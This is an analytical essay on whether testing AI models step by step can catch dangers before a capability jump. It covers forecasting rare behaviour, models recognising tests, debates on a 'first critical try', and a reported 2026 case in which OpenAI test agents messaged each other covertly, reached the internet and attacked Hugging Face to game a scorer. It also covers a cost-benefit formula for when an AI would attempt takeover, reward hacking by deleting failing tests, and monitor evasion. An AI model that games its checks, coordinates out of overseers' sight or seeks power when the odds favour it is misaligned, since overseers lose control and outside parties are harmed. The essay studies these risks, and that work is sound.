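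They tried the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using another model to write up to 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, though most of the probabilities were tiny.

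The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false comfort. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the questions.

They also forecast misaligned actions. They gave a model many sets of background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. A model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does when it has the opportunity to act.

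All these forecasts assume that users will ask questions like those in the test, but people who try to misuse a model change their questions when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast against more than a few hundred thousand questions, far fewer than a popular chatbot gets in a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a reliable forecast using related statistics, but it used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to predict the other 70%, which is only a little more than twice as many requests.

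More importantly for capability jumps, the method covers only one model. The probabilities in the table come from a particular set of weights, and further training changes all of them, so a developer has to measure the probabilities again for each new model. This is well worth doing because it can reveal a rare fault before release, but someone must build and run the new model first. Testers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability.

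### A developer's list of abilities

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and listed the abilities that had appeared as the loss fell.

| Pretraining loss | What the models could do |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Hold a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Make good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | Do transformative work in cybersecurity and mathematics |
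| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki wrote that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be, and he said OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

The list is not strong evidence that particular losses cause particular abilities, because Pachocki drew it up afterwards from a handful of models and was arguing for loss as a shared measure of progress. But he knows the company's unreleased results and had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little it knew.

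His account suggests a practical use for scaling laws. If a company can predict that its next model will reach a loss of 0.70, it knows roughly when to look for new abilities, even if it doesn't know which ones. It could set aside more time for testing and invite specialists from many fields to take part before giving the model to its own staff.

Developers can notice a new ability much more easily when they already have a test for it, as OpenAI found with mathematics. Its staff were already testing models on unsolved problems, so they noticed immediately when one began to solve them. Without those tests, they might have learned of the ability only when a mathematician happened to ask a model to solve such a problem. Lee and colleagues think AI differs fundamentally from older engineering because developers discover what an AI system can do after training it, whereas designers specify what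 an aircraft should do before it is built.

### From skills to effects

Predicting a model's effects in the world also requires predicting how people will behave. Forecasters in 2026 made mistakes in both directions. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, while METR put Anthropic's overall acceleration at about a factor of two. Naam found that well-known forecasts had greatly overestimated the length of tasks AI agents could complete in real research.

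Some effects are hard to measure even after they happen. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many programmers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. This complicates any study that times each task. If a programmer finishes four tasks in a day, and each was open all day, the work would seem to have become slower judging by the timings alone.

More generally, the journalist Lee argues that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work. People often have to find out what needs doing, their goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. He expects this difference to matter more as AI takes on tasks that last weeks or months, because employers struggle to judge people's performance on such work too.

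### Tests that models outgrow

Forecasting a model's abilities requires past measurements, but models soon score too close to the maximum on a good test for it to measure further progress. Lee gives the example of MMLU, an exam with questions on subjects from history to genetics. The best model scored 43.9% when researchers published the exam in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without access to the answer key. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

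METR's time horizon estimates had a similar problem early in 2026. METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 software tasks in METR's collection that take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the model's estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

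Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and experienced programmers may have to leave their jobs to do it. METR has since added much longer tasks, but it has to keep adding longer ones as models improve.

Tests of hacking became outdated even faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that AI agents from the security company Armadin beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, Armadin's co-founder considered those benchmarks useless. He has a reason to say so because his company sells security testing, but Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 also warned that tests meant to last for years were becoming outdated in months.

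Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because it lacks some dangerous skill. Failing a test of that skill supports the argument. Once a model passes, the test shows only that it has at least that much skill, and the next model will pass too, whether it is slightly better or ten times better. The test can therefore miss a large jump if the previous model already had the top score.

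### Tests that models recognise

A model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour. Pachocki expects this to happen more often as loss falls. He also expects the main methods of checking whether models are aligned to become less reliable.

Test results can mislead developers even if the model has no secret plan. During training, developers reward good behaviour, often on artificial tasks that resemble tests. The model may learn to behave well on those tasks but not elsewhere, much as Yudkowsky's tank-spotting network learned to recognise cloudy days instead of tanks. A more capable model will usually be better at telling artificial tasks from real ones, so its test results may become less informative as its mistakes become more dangerous.

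Suppose a model completes 10,000 trials without a serious failure, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03%. If it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 1,000 are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to 0.3%. If it did so in all of them, the trials are no evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use. The developer usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognised.

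Forecasts of rare behaviour also become less reliable when models can recognise tests. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from users' past questions and measuring the same probabilities continuously while people use the model. Both would help, because real requests contain no signs of a test. But the most dangerous situations rarely appear in past requests. For example, no company has thousands of records of users giving a model control of a data centre, so testers have to invent that situation, which makes the test easier to recognise.

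## Would gradual progress be enough to make testing work?

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the argument for catastrophe holds even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the developer tests every one. He argues that at some point a small increase in capability will take AI from being unable to overpower humanity to being able to.

He described this "first critical try" in 2022. He wrote that people can learn a lot from systems too weak to kill everyone, but once they run one strong enough to do so, they can't learn from a sufficiently bad mistake. He would have settled for a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought people could probably solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

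In a later debate he compared AI to a dragon that a city raises from birth. The keepers only have experience with the dragon while it is too young to burn the city down. If it takes ten years to grow up instead of a day, they get more experience with a young dragon, but still none with one that could burn the city down.

Engineers can usually rely on low-stakes tests because a bridge behaves the same way whether or not its collapse would be a disaster. An AI with goals of its own might behave differently when the stakes are high. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Even if the person hasn't changed, they might repay the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing, then steal the billion.

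A little algebra shows how good behaviour could depend on weakness. Suppose an AI wants to take control, would gain *G* if it succeeded and would lose *L* if it failed. If its chance of success is *p*, trying is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

If *G* and *L* are equal, the AI tries to take control only when its chance of success is above 50%. A developer could test four models in a row with chances of 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%, and all four would behave well. The fifth, at 60%, would try to take control, though it was no bigger a step than the one before. A more reckless AI, with 19 times as much to gain as to lose, would try at any chance above 5%. The model with a 20% chance would then try and have an 80% chance of failing, so the developer would probably get a warning. How much gradual progress helps depends partly on how reckless the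 early systems are. It also depends on what developers do after a failed attempt, since they might train the AI to be more cautious without changing its goals.

### Learning something and learning enough

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he expects ordinary trial and error before then to reveal a lot about which methods work. He accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the need to succeed on the first critical try with an inability to learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

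The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar point in 2024. He wrote that people still learn from failures that don't kill everyone, and might even catch an AI trying to take over. A critical try also isn't always frightening. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try because the water might contain a deadly poison, but people drink it because that is very unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, such as the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith's main worry is that people may be unable to do this with AI.

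Yudkowsky answered such replies in a 2026 essay. He agreed that people can learn from weaker systems, but wrote that they may not learn enough. He had come to think that the phrase "one shot" invited misunderstanding, and suggested "Irretrievability Problem" instead.

His examples come from projects that had plenty of earlier experience behind them. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1992. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers. Eleven months later, three days before the probe was due to enter Mars orbit, they lost contact with it. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes, then exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of leakage without gravity.

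Engineers can't always correct such mistakes after launch. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when NASA sent it a software update by radio in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A developer who plans to fix a powerful AI by retraining it is also relying on a repair mechanism that the fault might break.

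The Maginot Line is the example most relevant to gradual progress. France began building this line of forts in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its generals thought the forest would delay an attacker long enough for them to send troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than expected. Their units arrived one after another, but France could not redesign its defences between arrivals.

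Readers pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and won, so a single try doesn't make failure likely. An AI attempting to take over might also have only one try. Yudkowsky chose projects that failed, so they are weak evidence of how often people succeed, but they are more useful for showing why some lessons don't carry over. Mars Observer's engineers needed tests that showed how a valve would behave over eleven months, much as AI developers need tests that show whether a model behaves well for reasons that will still apply once it could take over.

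Yudkowsky doubts that researchers can make the problems of superintelligence appear early enough to solve them. He suggested in 2022 that about half of these problems will appear only after AI systems start deceiving their developers, if deception is typical in how early it appears. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early in the laboratory, but they would have to guess what the problems were, reproduce them faithfully and find solutions that also worked on later, stronger systems.

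The two sides therefore disagree about how much of what people learn from early experiments will apply to later systems, and neither has a way to measure it. Christiano's distinction refutes the claim that early experiments are useless, but people could learn a great deal from them and still not learn the one thing they needed to know.

### One AI or many?

The first critical try is easiest to picture with a single AI that could defeat everyone else. Carlsmith calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage and distinguishes four ways AI systems could have it.

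| Who could disempower humanity | Could people avoid ever being in this position? |
|---|---|
| One AI, without help from other AIs | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it |
| Several AIs that coordinate | Harder, because people may need some of those AIs to guard against the others |
| Several AIs that seek power separately within a short time | Harder still, because preventing the AIs from coordinating is not enough |
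| Several AIs that seek power separately over a long time | Easier than the short-term case, because people can respond to each one in turn |

A company might need one very capable AI to protect its computers from another. This could prevent any single AI from taking over, but the AIs might still succeed if they all acted together.

Some invented numbers show why the difference between the last two rows matters. Suppose there are ten powerful AI systems, each with a 10% chance of seeking power in a given month. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten do so in the same month is one in ten billion. The chance that at least one does is about 65%, so people would probably see one system fail while the other nine still worked, and could learn from it. If all ten are copies of one model and a war or blackout gives them all the same opportunity, the chance that they all act together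 could be close to 10%, and people would have had no smaller failure to learn from first.

So developers may be able to avoid some critical tries. But good tests of each system on its own would not be enough, because developers would also need to know how the systems behave together.

### Years with human-level AI

*The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, says that many problems of superintelligence do not naturally appear in weaker, safer systems. People would therefore have to solve them on the first critical try, with little time for experiments. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that this leaves out what might be the most important years. If AIs roughly as good as people at programming and research exist for several years before superintelligence, people could study them, use them for alignment research and have them help with security.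 One critic thought three such years would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. Shlegeris still put the chance of a takeover at about 35%.

He argued that two levels of capability matter: the level at which AIs start plotting against people and the level at which they could win. If AIs start plotting well before they could win, researchers can study the plotting in AIs too weak to succeed. If they start well after, people will have very capable AIs that are not plotting and can help with alignment. The worst case is that the two levels are about the same, and he saw no strong reason to expect that.

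In both of the better cases, work done with earlier AIs still has to hold up for later ones. If AIs start plotting early, the cure that works on weak AIs has to work on strong ones too. Another participant replied that the earlier plotting starts, the less those weak AIs will resemble the strong ones. If plotting starts late, the helpful AIs have to do good alignment research on their successors, and people have to be able to tell whether that research is good.

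Yudkowsky illustrated his doubts with a hypothetical example in which two dozen things change between the systems people can safely study and the first one that could kill them. Researchers notice early signs of 12 changes and deliberately reproduce six more, but never think of the other six. He said everyone would die if those six changes caused a third of the researchers' solutions to fail.

A reader objected that one working safeguard might be enough. For example, developers could use several monitors and shut a model down if any of them detected a plot. Whether this helps depends on how the safeguards combine. Suppose each has a two-thirds chance of still working after the unexpected changes, and they fail independently.

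| Number of solutions | Chance of success if all must work | Chance of success if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 30% | 96% |
| 6 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 18 | 0.07% | Almost 100% |

Neither column is realistic. Monitors, like tests, may all fail for the same reason. But Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the assumption that losing a third of the solutions is fatal, which he did not defend in his example.

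He also doubted that companies would stop to learn. Claude Sonnet was deleting tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code, he said, and nobody had halted AI development over it. Shlegeris replied that thoughtful researchers who had solved such cheating in one model could probably expect the solution to survive another tenfold increase in effective compute, but he expected real companies to be "wildly more reckless" than that. So he was arguing that people could learn from gradual progress, without predicting that they would.

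The same dispute followed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one chance. She thought the book's argument depended on a radical break between present AI and superintelligence, but Yudkowsky denied this. The book's online supplement, as quoted by a commenter on *More Was Possible*, also says that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to the argument.

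In a discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier clarified that she thought gradual progress might make everything fine, not that it would. The book, by contrast, had set out to show that everyone would certainly die. She also doubted that an AI could take over the world as soon as it reached a certain level of intelligence. It might need new biology, for instance, which takes slow real-world experiments, and its chances would depend on what people and other AIs did. That could leave a wide range of capability in which AIs surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity. Her argument is strong against the claim that doom is certain but weaker as reassurance, because people might not know where that range ended.

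### Faults that small steps leave hidden

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, gives reasons why testing could fail long before any critical try. He grants that people will probably survive if they can see the problems and keep fixing them. But he thinks sudden leaps and deliberate deception are only the best-known ways for this to go wrong, not the most robust ones.

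Wentworth's simplest example is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but also stop their programs from reporting others. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score a chatbot's answers, has the same flaw. It corrects the faults that people notice but favours whatever they overlook.

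Suppose a model has 100 faults, and people can see half of them. Training removes 45 of the 50 visible faults and none of the hidden ones. The model now has 55 faults, of which people can see only five. A tester who judged it by visible faults would think it had improved tenfold, though the total number of faults had fallen by less than half. The result would be worse if training had turned some visible faults into hidden ones.

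Companies and governments routinely hide problems from themselves, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth argues that this is because the species was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. That plausibly explains why humanity avoided extinction, but history also shows that people often find hidden problems eventually, usually after a disaster.

Other faults stay hidden because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the owner shares the plans online without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly but slowly damaged people's brains. Neither a short laboratory test nor the release of ten slightly different leaded fuels, one after another, would have revealed the damage.

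The last difficulty is that people may be unable to measure what they want. Wentworth borrows an example from Christiano that compares persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether he should. A developer can improve an AI's persuasion by trial and error because votes are easy to count. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide, because nobody has a simple way to score whether he decided well.

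A reader objected that iteration can work to different degrees, because fields differ in how quickly and reliably they get feedback, and researchers can often restate a problem to get more of it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* considers a hopeful case in which an AI already accepts correction in situations like those in its training, and people try to develop it into one that accepts correction everywhere. Its author still thinks that trying to build such a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

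Better theory would help, but theories also come from experience. Newton's law of gravity described the planets very well until astronomers measured Mercury's orbit closely, and only Einstein's new theory explained the discrepancy. One essayist argued in 2026 that every technical plan for aligning superintelligence includes a step that can't be tested beforehand, because all the evidence comes from a world without superintelligence. This applies to mathematical theories as well as to experiments on chatbots.

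The essayist disagreed with Wentworth on one point, arguing that people can make iteration more likely to work, whereas Wentworth writes as if they will just find themselves in a world where it does or doesn't. They can keep a record of which predictions came true, limit the damage a failure could do, and go slowly enough to learn from each model. These measures would still leave a last step that can't be tested in advance, though they might make it smaller.

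### Lessons that are three models old

Releasing models slowly matters even if each one is only slightly better than the last. Suppose a company takes six months to find, understand and fix a fault, and releases a new model every two months. If the fault first appears in model 1, the company will be releasing model 4 by the time it has a fix. If it released a model every two weeks, it would be on model 14.

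The number of models matters less than how much more capable they have become, which is

rate of progress × time needed for the repair

Suppose the fault becomes visible at a score of 100 on some capability scale, and its harm becomes irreversible at 108. The company tests every model, and its steps are small enough that one model scores between 100 and 108, so it notices the fault immediately. It may still not have time to fix the fault before a later model reaches 108.

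| Points gained per month | Months until the harm is irreversible | When a six-month repair is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 10 months early |
| 1 | 8 | 2 months early |
| 2 | 4 | 2 months late |
| 4 | 2 | 4 months late |

Speeding up progress from one point a month to two is enough to make a successful repair fail. METR estimated about that much acceleration for Anthropic's models, but the other numbers here are invented.

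AI could speed up repairs too. If it doubled the speed of both, the six-month repair would take three months and be ready a month early. But AI can't easily speed up some parts of a repair. Users may need months to run into a fault, and a hospital or power company may take just as long to install the fix. Better programmers also can't shorten the wait for a harm that takes ten years to appear, as some effects of lead do.

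The company could also stop at 100 until it had repaired the fault. The table assumes that it doesn't, because it doesn't realise how serious the fault is or because it fears falling behind a competitor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how slowly a developer can understand a warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give these dates:

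| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage in an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents start a new message board and get back onto the internet |
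| 11 July | Agents gain control of some Hugging Face servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has contained the attack and told the police, announces it without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI saw the first signs about eight weeks before it understood them. The people who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board, so they fixed the damaged service and restarted the tests. The agents then took about three days to get from their new message board into Hugging Face. This was a small example of the repair problem, and it had more to do with one team's knowledge not reaching another than with any jump in capability. The model behind most of the activity was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

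The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and separately gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's production setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test, so users of the public product faced much less danger than the test suggests. But a developer can't learn what happens when safeguards fail if it always tests with all of them on, and when it turns them off, it has to contain what the models do.

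METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. But they misunderstood the scorer. Most already had the answer it required, so attacking another company did not raise their scores.

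Carlsmith had suggested that people might prevent AIs from coordinating, but here OpenAI failed to prevent it among agents it had meant to isolate. However, some agents read the messages and refused to take part, even though most of the activity came from copies of one model.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and learned specific lessons from it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It paused some training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also began requiring monitors that read the models' written reasoning during more of its training and tests. Anyone responding to one of the most severe alerts is expected to pause the activity if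 they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Other developers had to wait for the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) described pressure on OpenAI in July, and the company published its full technical report on 26 August. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. Aviation has had a similar system for logging and investigating incidents for decades.

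The outside investigation of this incident fell well short of that. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. OpenAI had also withdrawn the main model, which was responsible for about 95% of the activity, from research use. That was a sensible precaution, but a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* complained that it prevented the investigators from experimenting on the model. They could only read what the agents had done, without changing the conditions to find out why.

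These events offer some support for Shlegeris's side of the debate. Dangerous behaviour appeared in systems that were far from able to defeat humanity, and people noticed it and changed how they worked. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That result may not carry over to stronger models. The agents often wrote plainly what they were doing, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. Catching them is a useful test of a monitor, but it doesn't show how well the monitor would work against an AI trying to hide from it.

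## Can the steps be kept small enough to test?

Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes that the steps can be kept small enough to test. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how the company plans to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. But they think they would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of the time to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

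They therefore prepare for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave anything more powerful until they have more evidence about it. This is sensible as long as the more powerful systems don't arrive early. The plan relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capability will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with compute, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to these inputs.

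Shah and colleagues can tolerate a model suddenly improving at a task if it doesn't go from complete failure to reliable success in one step, if such surprises are rare enough to deal with as they come, and if the improvement stays within a narrow skill. They think a moderately large jump carries only some risk, because the worst harms require complicated plans that an unreliable model would probably get wrong.

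By that standard, Claude Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack were tolerable, because the model was still far from reliable. But unreliability is much less protection against a real attacker who loses little by failing and can try again. If the attempts are independent and the defenders don't notice the failures, a 30% chance of success per attempt becomes an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

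### The case for approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues give four arguments for their assumption. One is that large jumps have been rare in other technologies, and they cite the AI Impacts study as evidence. They also expect progress to be especially smooth in heavily funded fields, because thousands of researchers split a problem into many smaller ones, and whoever solves one of these soon runs into the next bottleneck.

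They also argue that broad measures of AI capability have risen smoothly. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute the model needed. Another, less reassuring study extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in compute and was off by up to 20 percentage points.

They searched for single tasks on which models had gone straight from guessing to more than 90% accuracy and found only a handful, including mathematical word problems for GPT-3 and a test named Hindsight Neglect for GPT-4. In both cases compute had risen about tenfold or more, so testing a model of intermediate size might have given warning of the change. Finally, they argue that specific predictions of future jumps are unconvincing. They take most seriously the prediction that many abilities might appear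 at once when a model's reasoning becomes coherent enough.

Most of the AI evidence comes from enlarging models built by the same basic method. Shah and colleagues think a sudden gain from a very different training technique is unlikely but don't rule it out, and they write that a complete change of approach would force them to reconsider their plan. So approximate continuity doesn't address Bengio's scenario, in which someone finds a much better algorithm. Shah and colleagues assume this won't happen soon.

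They also mention a kind of jump that needs no new model. Someone outside the company might find a way to make a released model much more capable by prompting or equipping it differently. Its users would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety, however carefully the developer had spaced its training runs.

Approximate continuity also doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a month. Suppose a company's staff do 100 person-years of research in one month, and AI lets the company do 10,000 the next. Capability might leap during that second month and still be on trend, because research effort is one of the inputs. Shah and colleagues recognise this and propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. Safety research would then keep pace only if AI is about as useful for it as for improving capability. They expect this to be true in the near future but find it hard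 to predict after that.

OpenAI has publicly adopted a similar assumption. In a 2025 statement on safety and alignment, the company wrote that it used to see AGI as a single decisive moment but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, a company can prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, and OpenAI gave its decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as an example. If AGI instead arrives through a series of systems, the company can learn from each one how to make the next one safe, and releasing models becomes part of the safety plan. But it would have little time to learn from each system if the avalanche of improvements that Pachocki thinks conceivable arrived.

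### When do a company's own rules require a test?

Developers used to fix the size of the steps in advance. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities each time "effective compute" rose fourfold, and also every three months. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute also counts improvements in algorithms, so halving the compute a model needs counts the same as doubling the compute it gets. A thousandfold increase would contain about five of Anthropic's steps or four of DeepMind's.

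These intervals would catch a new design that made pretraining more efficient, but they were less suited to a method like the one behind OpenAI's o1, which raised capability without lowering pretraining loss. A developer who estimated effective compute from loss would have recorded no step. The three-month rule would have caught the gain, though perhaps weeks after staff began using the model.

Later versions relied more on judgment. From October 2024, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. DeepMind's 2025 framework replaced the sixfold interval with regular tests of its strongest models, plus tests of any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. In principle, these additional tests cover gains from a new method, but only if someone suspects the increase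 beforehand.

Anthropic also set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as two years of progress in one year, which it has since said it crossed. In 2024 it estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, so two years of progress would be 35², or roughly a thousandfold. A single jump could cross this threshold if a new method added a year's progress overnight to an otherwise normal year. The company would find this out only by measuring the new model, so the threshold is better at showing that precautions have become urgent than at preventing a large step.

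The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a company do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, create no materially different dangers, and have no known differences that are likely to increase the risk. American medical regulators use a similar idea, called substantial equivalence, but a hip implant could qualify even though its combination of features was new. The European rule is stricter because any known change that might matter can disqualify a model.

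| Rule | What leads to new tests | Would a better method using the same compute lead to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute interval | Effective compute rises fourfold or sixfold | Yes if it lowers loss, but probably not if it works like o1's training |
| Calendar interval | A few months pass | Yes, possibly months late |
| Exceptional increase | The developer expects or notices an unusual gain | Only if the developer suspects it |
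| Acceleration threshold | Two years of progress in one year | If the gain is large, after someone has measured it |
| "Similarly safe or safer" | The developer cannot show that the model qualifies | Usually, unless the benchmarks miss the gain and the change seems harmless |

The old compute interval in Anthropic's policy had the advantage of applying during training as well as between models. In the thought experiment about a two-day run to superintelligence, such a rule could stop the training partway if the measure of effective compute registered the progress.

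All these rules also need good tests. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments that depend on what their models can do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pointed out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

### Does slow adoption supply the missing steps?

Perhaps developers don't need to take small steps, because users will adopt AI gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. But before a method has large effects, somebody has to turn it into a product, and people and organisations have to change how they work. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Nearly 40 years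 after Edison's first central power station, electric dynamos still had no visible effect on productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners rearranged the whole building around production lines.

They contrast AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve through a cycle of trying, collecting data and trying again. AlphaZero did this in a few hours because losing a game of chess hurts nobody. Cars took more than two decades because the danger forced companies to take small steps, moving to slightly harder traffic only after the cars had coped with easier traffic.

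A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why such caution is necessary. The software company Epic sold the tool after it did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew. The failure harmed patients, but other hospitals could learn from it.

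The argument is strong for products that a hospital or an airline has to choose to buy. It is weaker for uses that need nobody's approval, such as a criminal using a model for hacking. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, raised this objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, April 2025). She points out that the first disaster could come from whoever is least careful, even though careful professions determine how long AI takes to reach every job.

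Her main worry was about models used inside the companies that build them. A developer might put most of its effort into having AI improve AI, sell just enough to keep its investors happy, and only later apply the result to the rest of the economy. People outside the company would then encounter a very capable system without years of practice on weaker ones.

Narayanan thought this unlikely, because he expected AI to learn most of what it needs from real use. Cotra thought practice in simulations might be enough. For example, after ten million attempts at video games, a model might need only 10,000 real examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. They agreed on what evidence would help settle the question. Narayanan said he would be convinced if a company developed an AI's skill at a real-world task, such as planning a wedding, almost entirely in the laboratory. He also said his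 views would change substantially if AI systems inside the companies were rapidly gaining authority across broad areas, up to the level of team leader.

Some evidence of that kind now exists. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work since August and takes part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, and its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000. Leading a quarter of the research is less than the broad authority Narayanan had in mind, and Anthropic has kept selling its models, contrary to the scenario Cotra feared. Still, much AI use now happens where outsiders can't see it.

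The Hugging Face break-in is harder to reconcile with *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, so they treat the speed of progress in methods as not directly relevant. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them, before slow adoption could have protected anyone.

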